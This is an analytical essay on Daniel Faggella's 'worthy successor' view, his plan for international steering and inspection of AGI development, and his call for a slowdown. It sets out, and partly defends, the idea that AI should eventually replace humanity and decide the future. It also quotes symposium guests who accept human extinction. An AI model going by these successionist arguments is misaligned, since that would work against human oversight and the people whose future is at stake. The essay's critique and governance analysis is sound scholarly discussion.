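# Daniel Faggella's case for international coordination and a slowdown on AGI

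## Who Daniel Faggella is and what he means by a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella is an American market researcher, podcast host and essayist who writes about the long-term consequences of artificial intelligence. He wants progress towards artificial general intelligence to slow down and the great powers to govern its development together, with monitoring of companies and states. Unusually for someone who wants a slowdown, he also hopes that a greater intelligence will one day take over from humanity.

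Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Faggella mostly has in mind systems far beyond that level, which would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above earthworms. Posthumanism is the view that the future should or will belong to minds beyond present humans, whether those minds are altered humans or AI. AI successionism is the narrower view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and may replace it. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended one of Faggella's symposia in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She calls his circle successionist, though she found that some of the guests did not use that label for themselves.

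### Emerj and The Trajectory

Faggella founded the market research firm Emerj in 2012, at first under the name TechEmergence, to study where companies earn a return on AI. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, he led it as chief executive and head of research from 2018 to 2025 and still advises it. He helped pay for Emerj's growth by selling Science of Skill, an online business that taught self-defence, for over $1 million in 2017. According to Emerj's *Daniel Faggella*, his interest in what comes after humans dates to the end of 2012, when he came to believe that AI and neuroscience would drive further advances in intelligence and sentience.

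International bodies have invited him to speak, mostly about nearer-term problems. He spoke about deepfakes and security at the United Nations headquarters in New York, and about software-generated media at INTERPOL World 2019 in Singapore. The OECD page *Daniel Faggella* lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures. Inviting him to talk about deepfakes does not mean endorsing his views on what should follow humanity, and by his own account most of the executives he interviews dismiss those views. In 2024 he told the podcaster John Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that people who work close to AI in large companies mostly expect their children to be enjoying the family lake house in twenty or twenty-five years. He said some of them sincerely believe any other future is science fiction, and he suspects that others find the possibility too hard to face.

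In April 2024 he started The Trajectory, a podcast and newsletter on AGI and the transition to a posthuman world. In *Joscha Bach*, an interview with the cognitive scientist, Faggella lists the show's three questions: who holds power over AGI and what their incentives are, what kind of posthuman future people are or should be moving towards, and what to do about it. He billed that episode as the sixth and final one in a series called Worthy Successor, but by May 2026 the series had reached its twenty-first, *John Smart*. He has also published essays and a separate series of interviews on governance.

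Faggella maps the disagreements over AI on a three-by-three chart that he calls the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. "Intelligence trajectory" is his term for the path by which minds beyond present humans come to exist. The columns are three hopes for the future. Preservation means that nobody ever builds anything beyond humans. Progression allows enhanced brains and strong AI but keeps people at the centre, and ascension means minds that outgrow humans as humans outgrew microbes. The rows are methods, ranging from strict control through international collaboration to no regulation. Wood and Chace, in *The Political Singularity*, an episode of their London Futurists podcast, welcomed the chart as an alternative to sorting everybody into accelerationists and doomers. Faggella told Koetsier that he leaned towards ascension through collaboration, and that it might make sense to stay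 with progression for a little while. He therefore shares a goal with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants advanced AI as fast as possible and has no special loyalty to biological life, but he rejects its pace.

### The two traits

Faggella's main statement of the idea is his essay *A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI*. He also discussed it at length in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its warnings about advanced AI. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Shaun Sutner quotes a second formulation from Faggella's writing: an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, "ability to survive and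 (subsequently) moral value".

Capability does not guarantee moral value, though the word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows once a mind is capable and durable enough. Faggella therefore requires a worthy successor to be conscious and to have what he calls autopoiesis.

The first requirement for a worthy successor is consciousness. If an AI out-thought every human institution, repaired itself for a billion years and settled the galaxy, but felt nothing, there would be no pleasure or curiosity anywhere in its domain, and nothing that happened would be good or bad for it. A handover to such a system would end what made the future worth caring about, though it might look like a triumph from outside. The cosmologist Martin Rees sets the same condition for stepping aside in Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But there is no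 agreed test for machine consciousness, so the requirement will do little to restrain a company that believes its system meets it.

Autopoiesis is a biological term that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in the 1970s for the way a living cell continually produces itself. Faggella extends it to cover a mind's ability to keep evolving and to generate new experience and value. His conversation with Koetsier suggests why he wants this even in a mind that is already conscious and happy. People, he said, experience far more richness than the amino acids they came from, and there is presumably as much room above humans as there is between humans and amino acids. If so, a mind that locked itself into one blissful state would miss the richer experience it could still have developed.

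Faggella ranks plain bliss rather low. The most he hopes for individual people is that a greater intelligence, when it succeeds humanity, will upload them into "a sugar cube of compute", where they could live through a trillion years of simulated joy in perhaps six hours of Earth time. The simulation would last until the intelligence "decides to do something actually productive with that compute".

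Faggella wants the second trait, open-ended growth, because he thinks most of the value lies there. But a mind that keeps remaking itself can also remake the qualities that won people's approval, including its capacity to feel. Someone who judged it worthy at the handover would have no assurance about what it became a century later.

### Axiological cosmism and the flame

Both traits rest on an outlook he calls axiological cosmism. Axiology is the philosophical study of value, and he claims that the purpose of intelligence is to expand what is possible and valuable, beyond human needs. On this view, curing disease is good but only a small part of what intelligence is for. He told Koetsier that he would love to share in a "grand blossoming" of potentia into the galaxy. He takes the word "potentia" from Spinoza, who used it for a thing's power to exist and act. He doubts that he would have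 much to contribute, and compared his position to that of goldfinches, which have no say in criminal law.

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it at present. At the New York symposium, according to Vox, he asked the audience to consider that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could carry the flame much further, and with it kinds of experience no human can imagine, he saw no reason to insist on the old torch. He thought it silly to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He had earlier described to Sutner and his co-host a successor that populates galaxies and perhaps escapes into other dimensions.

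The torch image is good but slightly misleading. Nobody has reason to mourn the first torch when its fire passes to another, but experience can't be passed on that way because each experience belongs to a particular being. If humans die out while an AI feels joy, that joy is new, and the people who are gone receive none of it. The image makes replacement look like continuation, which Faggella would need to argue for.

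### From "no species lasts" to "build a successor"

Faggella starts from the history of life. Every earlier form has faded out, which he calls "attenuation", or turned into something else, and he sees no reason why humans should be exempt. He concludes that humanity can't continue unchanged forever, so it will either go extinct with nothing afterwards or transform. Since past transformations led from amino acids to Shakespeare, he thinks people should want another and try to make it a good one.

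The premise about species is fairly well supported. Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* says that 99.9% of all plant and animal species have already died out and infers by simple induction that humans will follow, though it grants that intelligence sets them apart. Even Samuel accepts that nobody can expect people to look the same in a thousand or a million years. But the fossil record doesn't show when humans will die out, and a species that might have a million years left has no need to appoint a successor this century.

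"Transformation" also covers both evolving into something else and being replaced by it. *Why I am not a successionist* contrasts human evolution from chimps with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, the llamas become clever and morally good, and they peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The chimps are gone at the end of both stories, but they have descendants only in the first. Faggella appeals to a history of descent, but an AI that people build and then hand the world to looks more like the llamas. He could avoid the comparison if humans merged with the machines. He calls that a "sparkling and lovely vision" but doubts that it is realistic.

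Even if change is certain, it doesn't follow that anyone should engineer it. Everyone dies, but few people conclude that they should design their own replacement. The inference works better as a case for insurance against extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. They consider an AI successor only for the case where something like climate change or an incurable virus has pushed humanity to the brink. *Why I am not a successionist* makes the same exception. Faggella wants much more than insurance, since he would call the ascent of posthuman minds "the great moral good" even if humanity were thriving.

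His case seems to rest mostly on a different claim, that AGI is coming and will push people aside whatever they prefer. According to Sutner, he thinks humanity would most likely fade out soon after AGI arrives, and that the best people could arrange might be "a nice way of bowing out". If that is right, companies are already making a successor without much thought about its quality, and somebody should think about it. This argument doesn't need the fossils, but it does assume that AGI is unavoidable in the end. Anyone who believes that governments could jointly hold AGI back for years should therefore explain why they couldn't hold it back for much longer.

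### Valuable to whom?

The remaining claim is that a successor could simply be better than humanity. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes several philosophical views on which a being might matter more than a human does. If human lives count for more than animal lives because people have richer pleasures and pains, a machine capable of vastly more happiness would count for more than a human. A view that ties moral standing to rational capacities could likewise rank a superhuman reasoner above humans, though Schwitzgebel notes that Kant's own version would not.

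Samuel denies that any such ranking gives people a reason to step aside. She argues that value is "always value to someone", not something judged from a cosmic vantage point, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. A mind's greater worth could oblige people to step aside only if there were a scale of value that belonged to no one in particular, and she thinks there is no such scale.

Faggella's best reply has to be reconstructed from his other views. He could accept her principle and point out that a conscious successor would be someone, so its joys would be valuable to it. The principle would then count against the unfeeling galaxy-builder, which he also rejects, but not against a feeling one. To exclude the feeling one too, she would have to claim that only value *to humans* can give humans reasons. That is much harder to defend, since people go to some trouble to spare animals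 pain that no human will ever feel. Faggella has already rejected this stronger claim. He told Koetsier that he disagreed with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who, by Faggella's account, gives posthuman value no weight because it isn't human.

He could then point to his own definition, which says people would *gladly* hand over to a worthy successor, so there is someone to whom it is valuable from the start. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines how this might happen on a personal scale, with someone coming to know a compassionate, poetic AI, preferring it to any hypothetical children, and letting it continue as a descendant. The research group Forethought argues that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what people would want if they were ideally reflective. In that case, Samuel's human standpoint and Faggella's cosmic one would eventually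 converge.

This partly supports his case. People can have reasons to care about the minds that come after them without being committed to giving those minds their place. Forethought itself sketches a bargain in which current values govern nearby space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Someone who only wanted the flame to spread could accept that bargain and leave humanity where it is.

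Faggella's definition also leaves open whose gladness counts. Samuel reports that most people are "definitely not okay" with replacement. If the "one" in the definition is anybody who admires the machine, his answer to Samuel rests on the taste of a few enthusiasts. If it means people in general, no laboratory can produce a worthy successor by engineering alone, because the public would also have to be glad of it.

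## His proposal for international governance

Faggella was considering whose approval should count years before he started The Trajectory. In two essays on Emerj's website, *The International Governance of AI* and *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed that nations jointly choose which posthuman futures to move toward, with the backing of the world's public, and monitor AI research so that nobody departs from the agreed course.

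Neither essay is dated, but Faggella probably wrote the governance essay in the second half of 2019. It mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which OpenAI announced on 22 July 2019. By 30 August he was discussing the race on a podcast, in an episode called *The AI Arms Race to Build Humanity's Successor*. Both essays belong to a series he announced in *An Intro to AI Power*, and an early instalment, *Regulation of AI as a Means to Power*, dates from May 2019. The SDGs essay comes straight after the governance essay in Emerj's list of the series.

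At the time, he expected super-powerful AI around 2040 to 2060, which left decades for diplomacy. Forecasters now expect it much sooner, but he has kept the plan. He gave listeners the governance essay as background for the December 2024 interview *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination*, and again for *Avoiding an AI Race While Keeping America Strong*.

### Unite or fight

Faggella starts his argument from psychological egoism, the old theory that people act in their own interest "at all times and under all circumstances", and points readers to the policy thinker Nayef Al-Rodhan, who has elaborated on it. He expects states and companies to act the same way. They will try to control AGI while looking benevolent, because whoever dominates it could gain "unassailable relative power" and perhaps found the last human empire. He therefore expects an arms race unless someone tries to prevent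 it.

He then argues that a war in the age of AGI could end humanity, through autonomous weapons, engineered diseases, nuclear strikes or AGI itself. He cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicted a "gigadeath" war that would kill billions. Faggella doesn't think people can escape the danger by giving up the technology, because he regards technological development as a kind of sped-up evolution that they can guide and perhaps slow, but can't stop. Since he expects minds beyond humans to arrive anyway, and competition for them could kill everyone, he concludes that the great powers must manage their arrival together, which is why the essay is subtitled "We Unite or We Fight".

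Faggella's argument needs only the premise that great powers rarely give up a large advantage out of goodwill, which few students of international politics would dispute. It doesn't need the stronger claim of psychological egoism, that people always act out of self-interest. Taken strictly, that claim is hard to reconcile with people who die for strangers, and if dying for a stranger also counts as self-interest, the claim no longer predicts anything.

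The claim that rivals must either unite or fight is more doubtful. The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies for forty years without doing either, because each deterred the other from attacking. In Perry World House's collection on the US-Chinese race, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps even argues that faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. Faggella would have to answer that AGI differs from nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can each keep the ability to destroy the other, but he thinks the winner of an AGI race could put itself beyond anyone's reach. A government that believed its rival was about to do so would have a motive to attack while it still could. *Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) compares the danger to passengers crashing a car by fighting over the wheel, long before they reach any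 destination.

Faggella also expects people to fight over which future to pursue. In the SDGs essay, he imagines some countries banning brain enhancement while others upgrade as many citizens as they can, and conflict among nations, parties and religious groups. Two countries could in principle resolve either this dispute or their race for power without resolving the other. His proposed body has a separate function for each problem.

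### Steering

Steering means that nations jointly decide which posthuman futures to approach and which to avoid. Faggella wants the international body to keep a "living map" of scenarios, revised as people learn more, and use it to direct research. He models this on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the United Nations' list of shared priorities such as ending poverty and hunger. Those goals mostly aim at relieving suffering, which is why countries could agree on them. He asks whether a planet of slightly happier people is the highest aim for a hundred years from now.

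In one of the futures he lists, people spend most of their time in virtual worlds, wired to computers that make them both productive and blissful. In another, AI does most of the economic work and people devote themselves to art, charity and relationships. A conscious superintelligence might turn whole planets into computing material, or humanity might ban brain augmentation and limit AI to remain the most advanced intelligence for as long as possible. Because he includes that last option, the body could decide against the worthy successor he hopes for.

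He would have nations plan backwards from the distant future, in five steps:

1. Agree on ultimate goals and values.
2. Identify good and bad scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years.
3. Do the same for the next 20 to 60 years.
4. Work out which policies and international norms would have to be in place now to reach the good near-term scenarios.
5. Decide what individuals, nations and organisations should do to shape those near-term scenarios.

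This order puts the hardest task first. Faggella observes that people can agree on what a better world looks like far more easily than on utopia, and very different governments have banned particular weapons. A body that started with the bad scenarios of the next few decades could reach step 4 without agreeing on what the universe is for. This would give him less than he wants, since nobody would have chosen a long-term goal, but it would cover the dangers that make the plan urgent.

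### Transparency

Transparency means monitoring companies and states to detect forbidden development. The body would set standards for the lawful development and use of AI and brain technology, and a global task force would look for stockpiling, aggression and reckless projects. It would also stop work on enhancements that the nations had judged unsafe for now. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for such bodies into seven models. Steering is close to its model of political consensus-building and norm-setting, and transparency is close to its model of enforcing standards or restrictions. Faggella wants both, though not necessarily inside the United Nations. He says he borrowed the SDGs because people know them, and that nations could use another vehicle.

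Faggella cites the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents, though he calls them limited and imperfect. Both depend on inspectors' ability to track physical materials. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a nerve agent needs particular chemicals whose production and shipment governments can declare and check. An AI program has no such ingredient, and Faggella writes that nobody could read the code on every computer connected to the internet, let alone on those that are not. He concludes that inspectors would need proxies, meaning signs of forbidden research that are easier to observe than the research itself.

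The essays don't name any proxies, but later proposals do. Faggella responded to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study in which 299 futurists rated possible institutions. According to Emerj's *The Business Implications of Global AGI Regulation and Oversight*, one option was a treaty confining the most powerful AI chips to international computing centres that all parties would have an equal right to use. The futurists rated this option 42%, compared with 47% for an agency that would certify national licensing systems.

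Chips are a promising proxy because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. But the same chips also run harmless services, so a large cluster proves little on its own, and better software lets a developer do more with fewer chips.

### Why steering fails without transparency

A simple game shows why selfish states would need the inspectors. Two powers, A and B, each choose between racing to AGI and holding back. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Faggella. A higher number means a better result for that power.

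| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore gets one more point by racing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

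Suppose steering succeeds completely, and both governments sign the map and sincerely agree that joint restraint is better than a joint race. They already preferred joint restraint, which is worth 3 points to each rather than 2, and each can still gain a point by cheating. The agreement records this shared preference, but it doesn't make complying safe or profitable.

Inspectors can make holding back the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that they catch a racer and *F* the penalty. Racing has an expected payoff of 4 − *pF* against a restrained rival and 2 − *pF* against a racing one, and holding back is better in both cases once *pF* exceeds 1. Inspectors must therefore catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2, but only a little over a fifth if it is 5. If the penalty is 1 or less, even perfect detection doesn't make restraint the better choice.

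Unreliable proxies make the condition harder to meet. If inspectors wrongly punish a restrained country with probability *q*, restraint also carries an expected penalty, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. With a penalty of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 20%, inspectors would have to catch more than 70% of real violators.

Faggella could object that a payoff of 2 is much too high for a race that might kill everyone. If the payoff is 0 instead, a power that is sure its rival will race does better to give way and take 1. But a power that expects its rival to hold back still gets 4 by racing and 3 by complying, so joint restraint needs the same inspections as before. Fear of war would be enough to secure joint restraint without them only if it also made racing alone look bad, for instance if the lone racer expected an attack or thought it might lose control of its own AGI.

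The penalty also has to come in time. Rivals can often keep a bargain without inspectors because each can punish the other later for breaking it, but a country that broke an AGI agreement might become too powerful to punish. Inspectors would therefore have to find a secret project while it was still at the research stage, and other countries would have to be willing to act immediately. Faggella says the body should deter violations as well as detect them, but he doesn't specify what the penalty would be or who would impose it on the United States or China.

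### Who would want such a body

In the SDGs essay, Faggella predicts how countries and companies would argue over the design. He divides them into the technologically powerful, who are likely to build and profit from strong AI, and the less powerful, who have little chance of doing either.

| Issue | Technologically powerful | Less powerful |
|---|---|---|
| International governance | Against, though companies that see it coming may embrace it early for political advantage | More likely to be in favour |
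| Membership | Permanent seats for themselves, as in the UN | No dominant permanent members |
| Speed | Perhaps faster, to extend their lead | Perhaps slower, so as not to fall further behind |
| Place of research | At home, where they say it is most effective | Partly in their own countries, for fairness |

If he is right, the countries most eager to join would be those with the least to give up. A hundred governments without advanced AI could found the body within a year, but the race would continue outside it. To bring in the countries leading in AI, the founders would probably have to offer them the permanent seats that everybody else resents. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), who studied earlier international regimes for lessons about AI, also list the difficulty of securing participation as a drawback of a central organisation.

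His forecast that powerful countries will oppose governance because they benefit from its absence fits awkwardly with his claim that an uncontrolled race may destroy them. In the game above, both racers would be better off under a pact with good inspections. Opposition makes most sense for a country that is well ahead and expects to stay there. Two roughly equal rivals would each have a selfish reason to want a body that could bind the other.

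### His own doubts

Faggella writes in the governance essay that there is "absolutely no clear path forward". In the SDGs essay he calls his proposal unreasonably optimistic, though he adds that many people once thought the United Nations impossible too. He also admits that ungoverned conflict might produce a more capable AI than governance would.

Faggella thinks agreement on distant goals or on how to regulate the technologies is probably impossible, and he considers the technologies' risks essentially impossible to forecast. These doubts make steering in its full form nearly unworkable, because a map of the next 200 years requires both forecasts and shared values. They are a much weaker objection to a short list of things that no country may build yet.

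He worries that transparency will be hard to enforce because "AI is just code". He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked what would have happened to the world if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by baking sand in a microwave oven. If AGI turns out to be that easy to make, inspectors will not keep up, whatever the penalty. If it needs enormous data centres for the first decade or so, inspectors can look for those during that time. The case for monitoring therefore depends on how much hardware AGI needs, which may change, so a pact built around chips would provide only temporary safety.

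His last worry is that a global bureaucracy would almost certainly be slower than the laboratories, since technology is already hard to govern within one country. Cihon and colleagues also warn that central institutions can be slow and brittle. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adds that extra bureaucracy could make a joint project fall behind its competitors. Faggella's version of steering is vulnerable to such delays because the body would allocate research and avoid duplicated experiments, as well as forbid some work. A country waiting its turn to run an approved experiment would have another reason to run it in secret.

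### Can selfish states build it?

Faggella believes everyone is selfish, but his proposal for cooperation doesn't require people to change. He dismisses both converting humanity to a single moral goal and teaching people to stop being selfish as "literally impossible". He asks instead for an order that spreads benefits widely and "hedges directly against selfish motives". Law works this way within countries, and in the introduction to the series he says that it bends people's motives towards peace. For example, selfish drivers stop at red lights that have cameras. His pessimism about people is therefore compatible with transparency, and is even the best argument for it.

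It leaves less room for the solidarity he also wants. He hopes that open borders for communication, automatic translation and student exchanges will help people recognise one another's humanity, and he invokes the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun, who wrote about the bonds that hold groups together. But the solidarity Ibn Khaldun described helped a tribe prevail over its rivals, and humanity has no rival tribe. As a fallback, Faggella suggests a shared feeling, which selfish people can also have, that aggression is undesirable because it risks mutual destruction.

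A harder problem is that the great powers would have to found, fund and obey the inspectorate, and by his own account each will try to bend it to its advantage. In Emerj's *AI Ethics at War*, the essay just before the governance one, he predicted that the harmonious world of AI ethics would split into factions as soon as real power was at stake, and his inspectorate would have a great deal of power. It could be stable only if each major state kept gaining more from its rival's restraint than it lost by its own, and he doesn't show that this would remain true once one of them pulled ahead.

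His hope for more democracies makes the plan even harder. He writes that "democracies go to war less", and that more of them would mean more peace and better collaboration, though he grants that this may be Western bias. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that democracies rarely fight *each other*, which has little bearing on the pact he needs between the United States and China. He lists China's Confucian values and its history of emperors among the obstacles to united governance. A pact that had to wait for China to become a democracy would come far too late, and a selfish ruling party would have good reason to stay out of a pact meant to make China democratic. His other essays give the party no reason to change either. In Emerj's *The USA-China AI Race*, he argued that China's top-down system gives it an advantage over the West in shaping the norms and rules for AI.

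The precedents Faggella cites suggest that he could drop the condition of democracy. China belongs to both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union let American inspectors visit its missile sites under a 1987 treaty. Inspectors can count chips in a dictatorship, though they would need more intrusive inspection rights because no free press could expose a hidden laboratory. Steering is harder to separate from democracy, because Faggella wants the world's people, as well as their leaders, to support the map. In China, nobody can freely ask the public which future it prefers.

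## Why someone who wants a successor to humanity asks for a slowdown

In 2025 Faggella presented his ideas to invited audiences in San Francisco and New York. Both included people from the laboratories building advanced AI, and both met to discuss what should come after humanity. He nevertheless told WIRED that he wanted AI progress to slow down.

### The two symposia

The first symposium took place in June 2025 in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. WIRED reported on it, and Tangermann retold that report for Futurism in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*. About 100 people attended, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* in Today's General Counsel. Faggella wrote on LinkedIn that they included founders of AI companies valued at up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI".

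The writer Ginevra Davis told the audience that hard-coding human values into AI may be futile. She proposed "cosmic alignment", designing AI to pursue values that people don't yet understand. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson argued in his talk that building AI without understanding consciousness is a gamble, because people may create something they can't control or trust. Tangermann also mentions the danger that people might enslave a being that can suffer.

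The two talks have different implications for timing. If Johnson is right, people should wait until they understand consciousness better. On Davis's view, waiting helps only if people come to understand the values she has in mind. If they never do, nobody will be able to check whether a machine has found those values.

Faggella sounded closer to Davis when he closed the event, invoking Spinoza and Nietzsche and urging people to look for undiscovered value in the universe. But his comments to WIRED fit better with Johnson's worry. He called his group "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", and said the purpose was to make sure "we're going in the right direction".

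He also told WIRED that such an event was necessary because of silence at the big laboratories. People there know that AGI is likely to end humanity, he said, but they "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it". This is not literally true, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But company leaders rarely discuss in public whether it could be good for AI to replace people, and incentives plausibly explain why. A firm that sells AI to ordinary customers has little to gain from telling them that it might be better if AI replaced them.

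The second symposium took place in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox could send a reporter only if she agreed not to name anyone she quoted except the keynote speakers. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he wouldn't mind if nobody survived, because AI has learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

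Faggella's criteria rule out that last answer, since a library also preserves human writing but has no feelings. Some of the people he invites would evidently accept a successor that met much weaker criteria than his.

### From the two traits to a delay

Faggella had outlined his reasoning to Koetsier a year before the symposia. He didn't believe that going as fast as possible would automatically produce a worthy successor. He said it would be a mistake to take "the first thing that smells like strong AI", run it on an enormous number of chips and expect value to flourish across the galaxy. He wanted coordination and forethought to avoid a recklessly fast arms race, and he thought people had "a lot more work" to do first. According to Faggella, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reasons in much the same way but gives more weight to the people and other creatures alive today and would want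 any ascent to be much more gradual.

Neither in that conversation nor in his quoted remarks to WIRED does Faggella give a length for the slowdown, or an event that should start or end it. He doesn't say that people must understand consciousness first, either. That condition is an inference from his definition of a worthy successor, and the argument behind it would run like this:

1. A successor is worthy only if it is conscious and can keep developing (his "autopoiesis").
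2. Nobody can yet test whether a machine is conscious.
3. Giving way to the wrong machine may be irreversible.
4. It is therefore worth waiting, provided that people can use the time to learn how to tell.

Researchers mostly approach the problem in step 2 through theories of human consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, including Bengio, listed features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as a central workspace that broadcasts information to the rest of the system. They checked existing AI systems against the list and found no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Many philosophers dispute this, and if they are right, a machine could have every feature on the list without being conscious.

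Asking a language model whether it feels anything doesn't help much, because it learns from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, and it could produce similar descriptions either way. People can't simply trust the company that built it either. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that companies have nothing to answer for if AI can never be conscious, which gives them a motive to say so. A company that wanted to present its system as humanity's heir would have a motive to claim that the system was conscious.

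Open-ended development is easier to observe, since engineers can watch whether a system keeps acquiring new abilities and interests over a year. But Faggella wants growth that continues for ages, which no trial run can establish.

In step 3, the point of no return comes earlier than the word "handover" suggests. Faggella told Sutner and his co-host that he didn't think people would have much control over how they faded out. If AGI will push people aside soon after it arrives, with or without a formal handover, then people have to do their checking before they build it, and a slowdown that applied only to giving AI more authority would come too late.

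By some accounts little time remains. In June 2025 Tangermann still thought AGI was a long way off. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither defined the term (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had just scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself. It scored 99.9% when the testers preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Two months later Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, by which he meant as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

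Faggella has in mind a successor far more capable than humans, and none of these systems is close to that. But ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, and no comparable test measures what a system feels, if it feels anything. If capability keeps improving at this rate and the science of consciousness doesn't, a machine able to take over will exist before anyone can tell whether it should take over.

### Does waiting pay?

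Whether to wait depends on how much people would learn and what they might lose. Suppose, for illustration, that racing has a probability *p* of producing a worthy successor, and that trying after a delay has a probability *q*. Let *r* be the probability that the delay forfeits the opportunity altogether, for example because a pandemic ends civilisation first or governments make a temporary ban permanent. According to Faggella's notes on their interview, Martin Rees fears this kind of loss most. Rees thinks squandering the chance of a more diverse and potent future would be worse than losing the human species.

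If every outcome without a worthy successor counts as zero, racing is worth *p* and delaying is worth (1 − *r*)*q*. Take *p* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.20.

| Chance of success after a delay (*q*) | Value of racing | Value of delaying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.32 | Delay |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.096 | Race |

The break-even point is *q* = 0.125. With a one-in-five risk of losing the opportunity, waiting has to raise the chance of success by more than a quarter to be worthwhile. If the risk were one in two, waiting would have to more than double that chance.

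The length of the delay hardly matters in itself to someone who thinks on Faggella's scale. If a successor could flourish for billions of years, starting fifty years late would sacrifice almost none of that time, a point the philosopher Nick Bostrom made about space settlement in 2003. A long delay is bad only because it gives more time for something to go permanently wrong.

The case therefore depends on whether people would learn enough while waiting. If nobody studied consciousness for ten years, *q* would be about the same as *p*. The blog Continuations calls for slower AI progress together with urgent work on a theory that makes testable predictions about consciousness in other species and in machines. That proposal is more complete than Faggella's because it includes a plan for using the extra time.

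Faggella suggested to Koetsier that research on brain-computer interfaces might help make AI conscious, by bringing people closer to the workings of neurons. Such an interface might also provide evidence, since a person connected to a machine could describe what the connection was like. But if the machine gradually took over producing those descriptions, they might sound the same even after the experience had gone. Decades of such research could quite possibly leave *q* near 0.12.

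Research may not be able to answer some of Faggella's questions. In the governance essay on Emerj's website, he asks people to admit that there is "no universal 'right' for values or morality". On that view, even if scientists one day established that a machine feels joy, they could never establish that its aims were correct. Judging whether it is a worthy successor would therefore remain partly a choice, however long people waited.

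The usual objection to delay, that a rival will race anyway, has less force against someone who cares only about the successor, because the rival also has some chance of producing a worthy one. Suppose that chance is also 0.10, and that being overtaken is the only way to lose the opportunity. Delaying is then worth 0.80 × 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.116, which beats racing even in the pessimistic case. Under these assumptions, delay is better whenever *q* is greater than *p*. A government that wants to control AGI could lose everything if its rival built it first, but someone who wants a worthy successor would lose only the benefit of having waited. On this point, Faggella's posthumanism makes his call for restraint easier to defend.

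The calculation also gives no value to the people alive now. Most people would value another century of human life highly, and including it would strengthen the case for delay. Counting some failures, such as a civilisation of suffering machines, as worse than zero would also strengthen the case if hurried work makes such failures more likely.

A delay would also give the public time to take part. Faggella talks of a coming "political singularity", which Wood and Chace describe as the moment when the general public realises that the most important political question has become whether to create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, under what conditions. If a worthy successor is one to which people would gladly hand over, they need time to consider it. They may also decide against it permanently, a risk that anyone who sincerely wants their consent has to accept and that Faggella would have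 to count as part of *r*.

### Verdon, Sutton and Carson

According to Vox, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc in 2022, describes it as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Anyone with that faith will think that *p* is already high and that waiting only adds risk. Faggella doesn't trust that drive to produce a worthy successor unaided.

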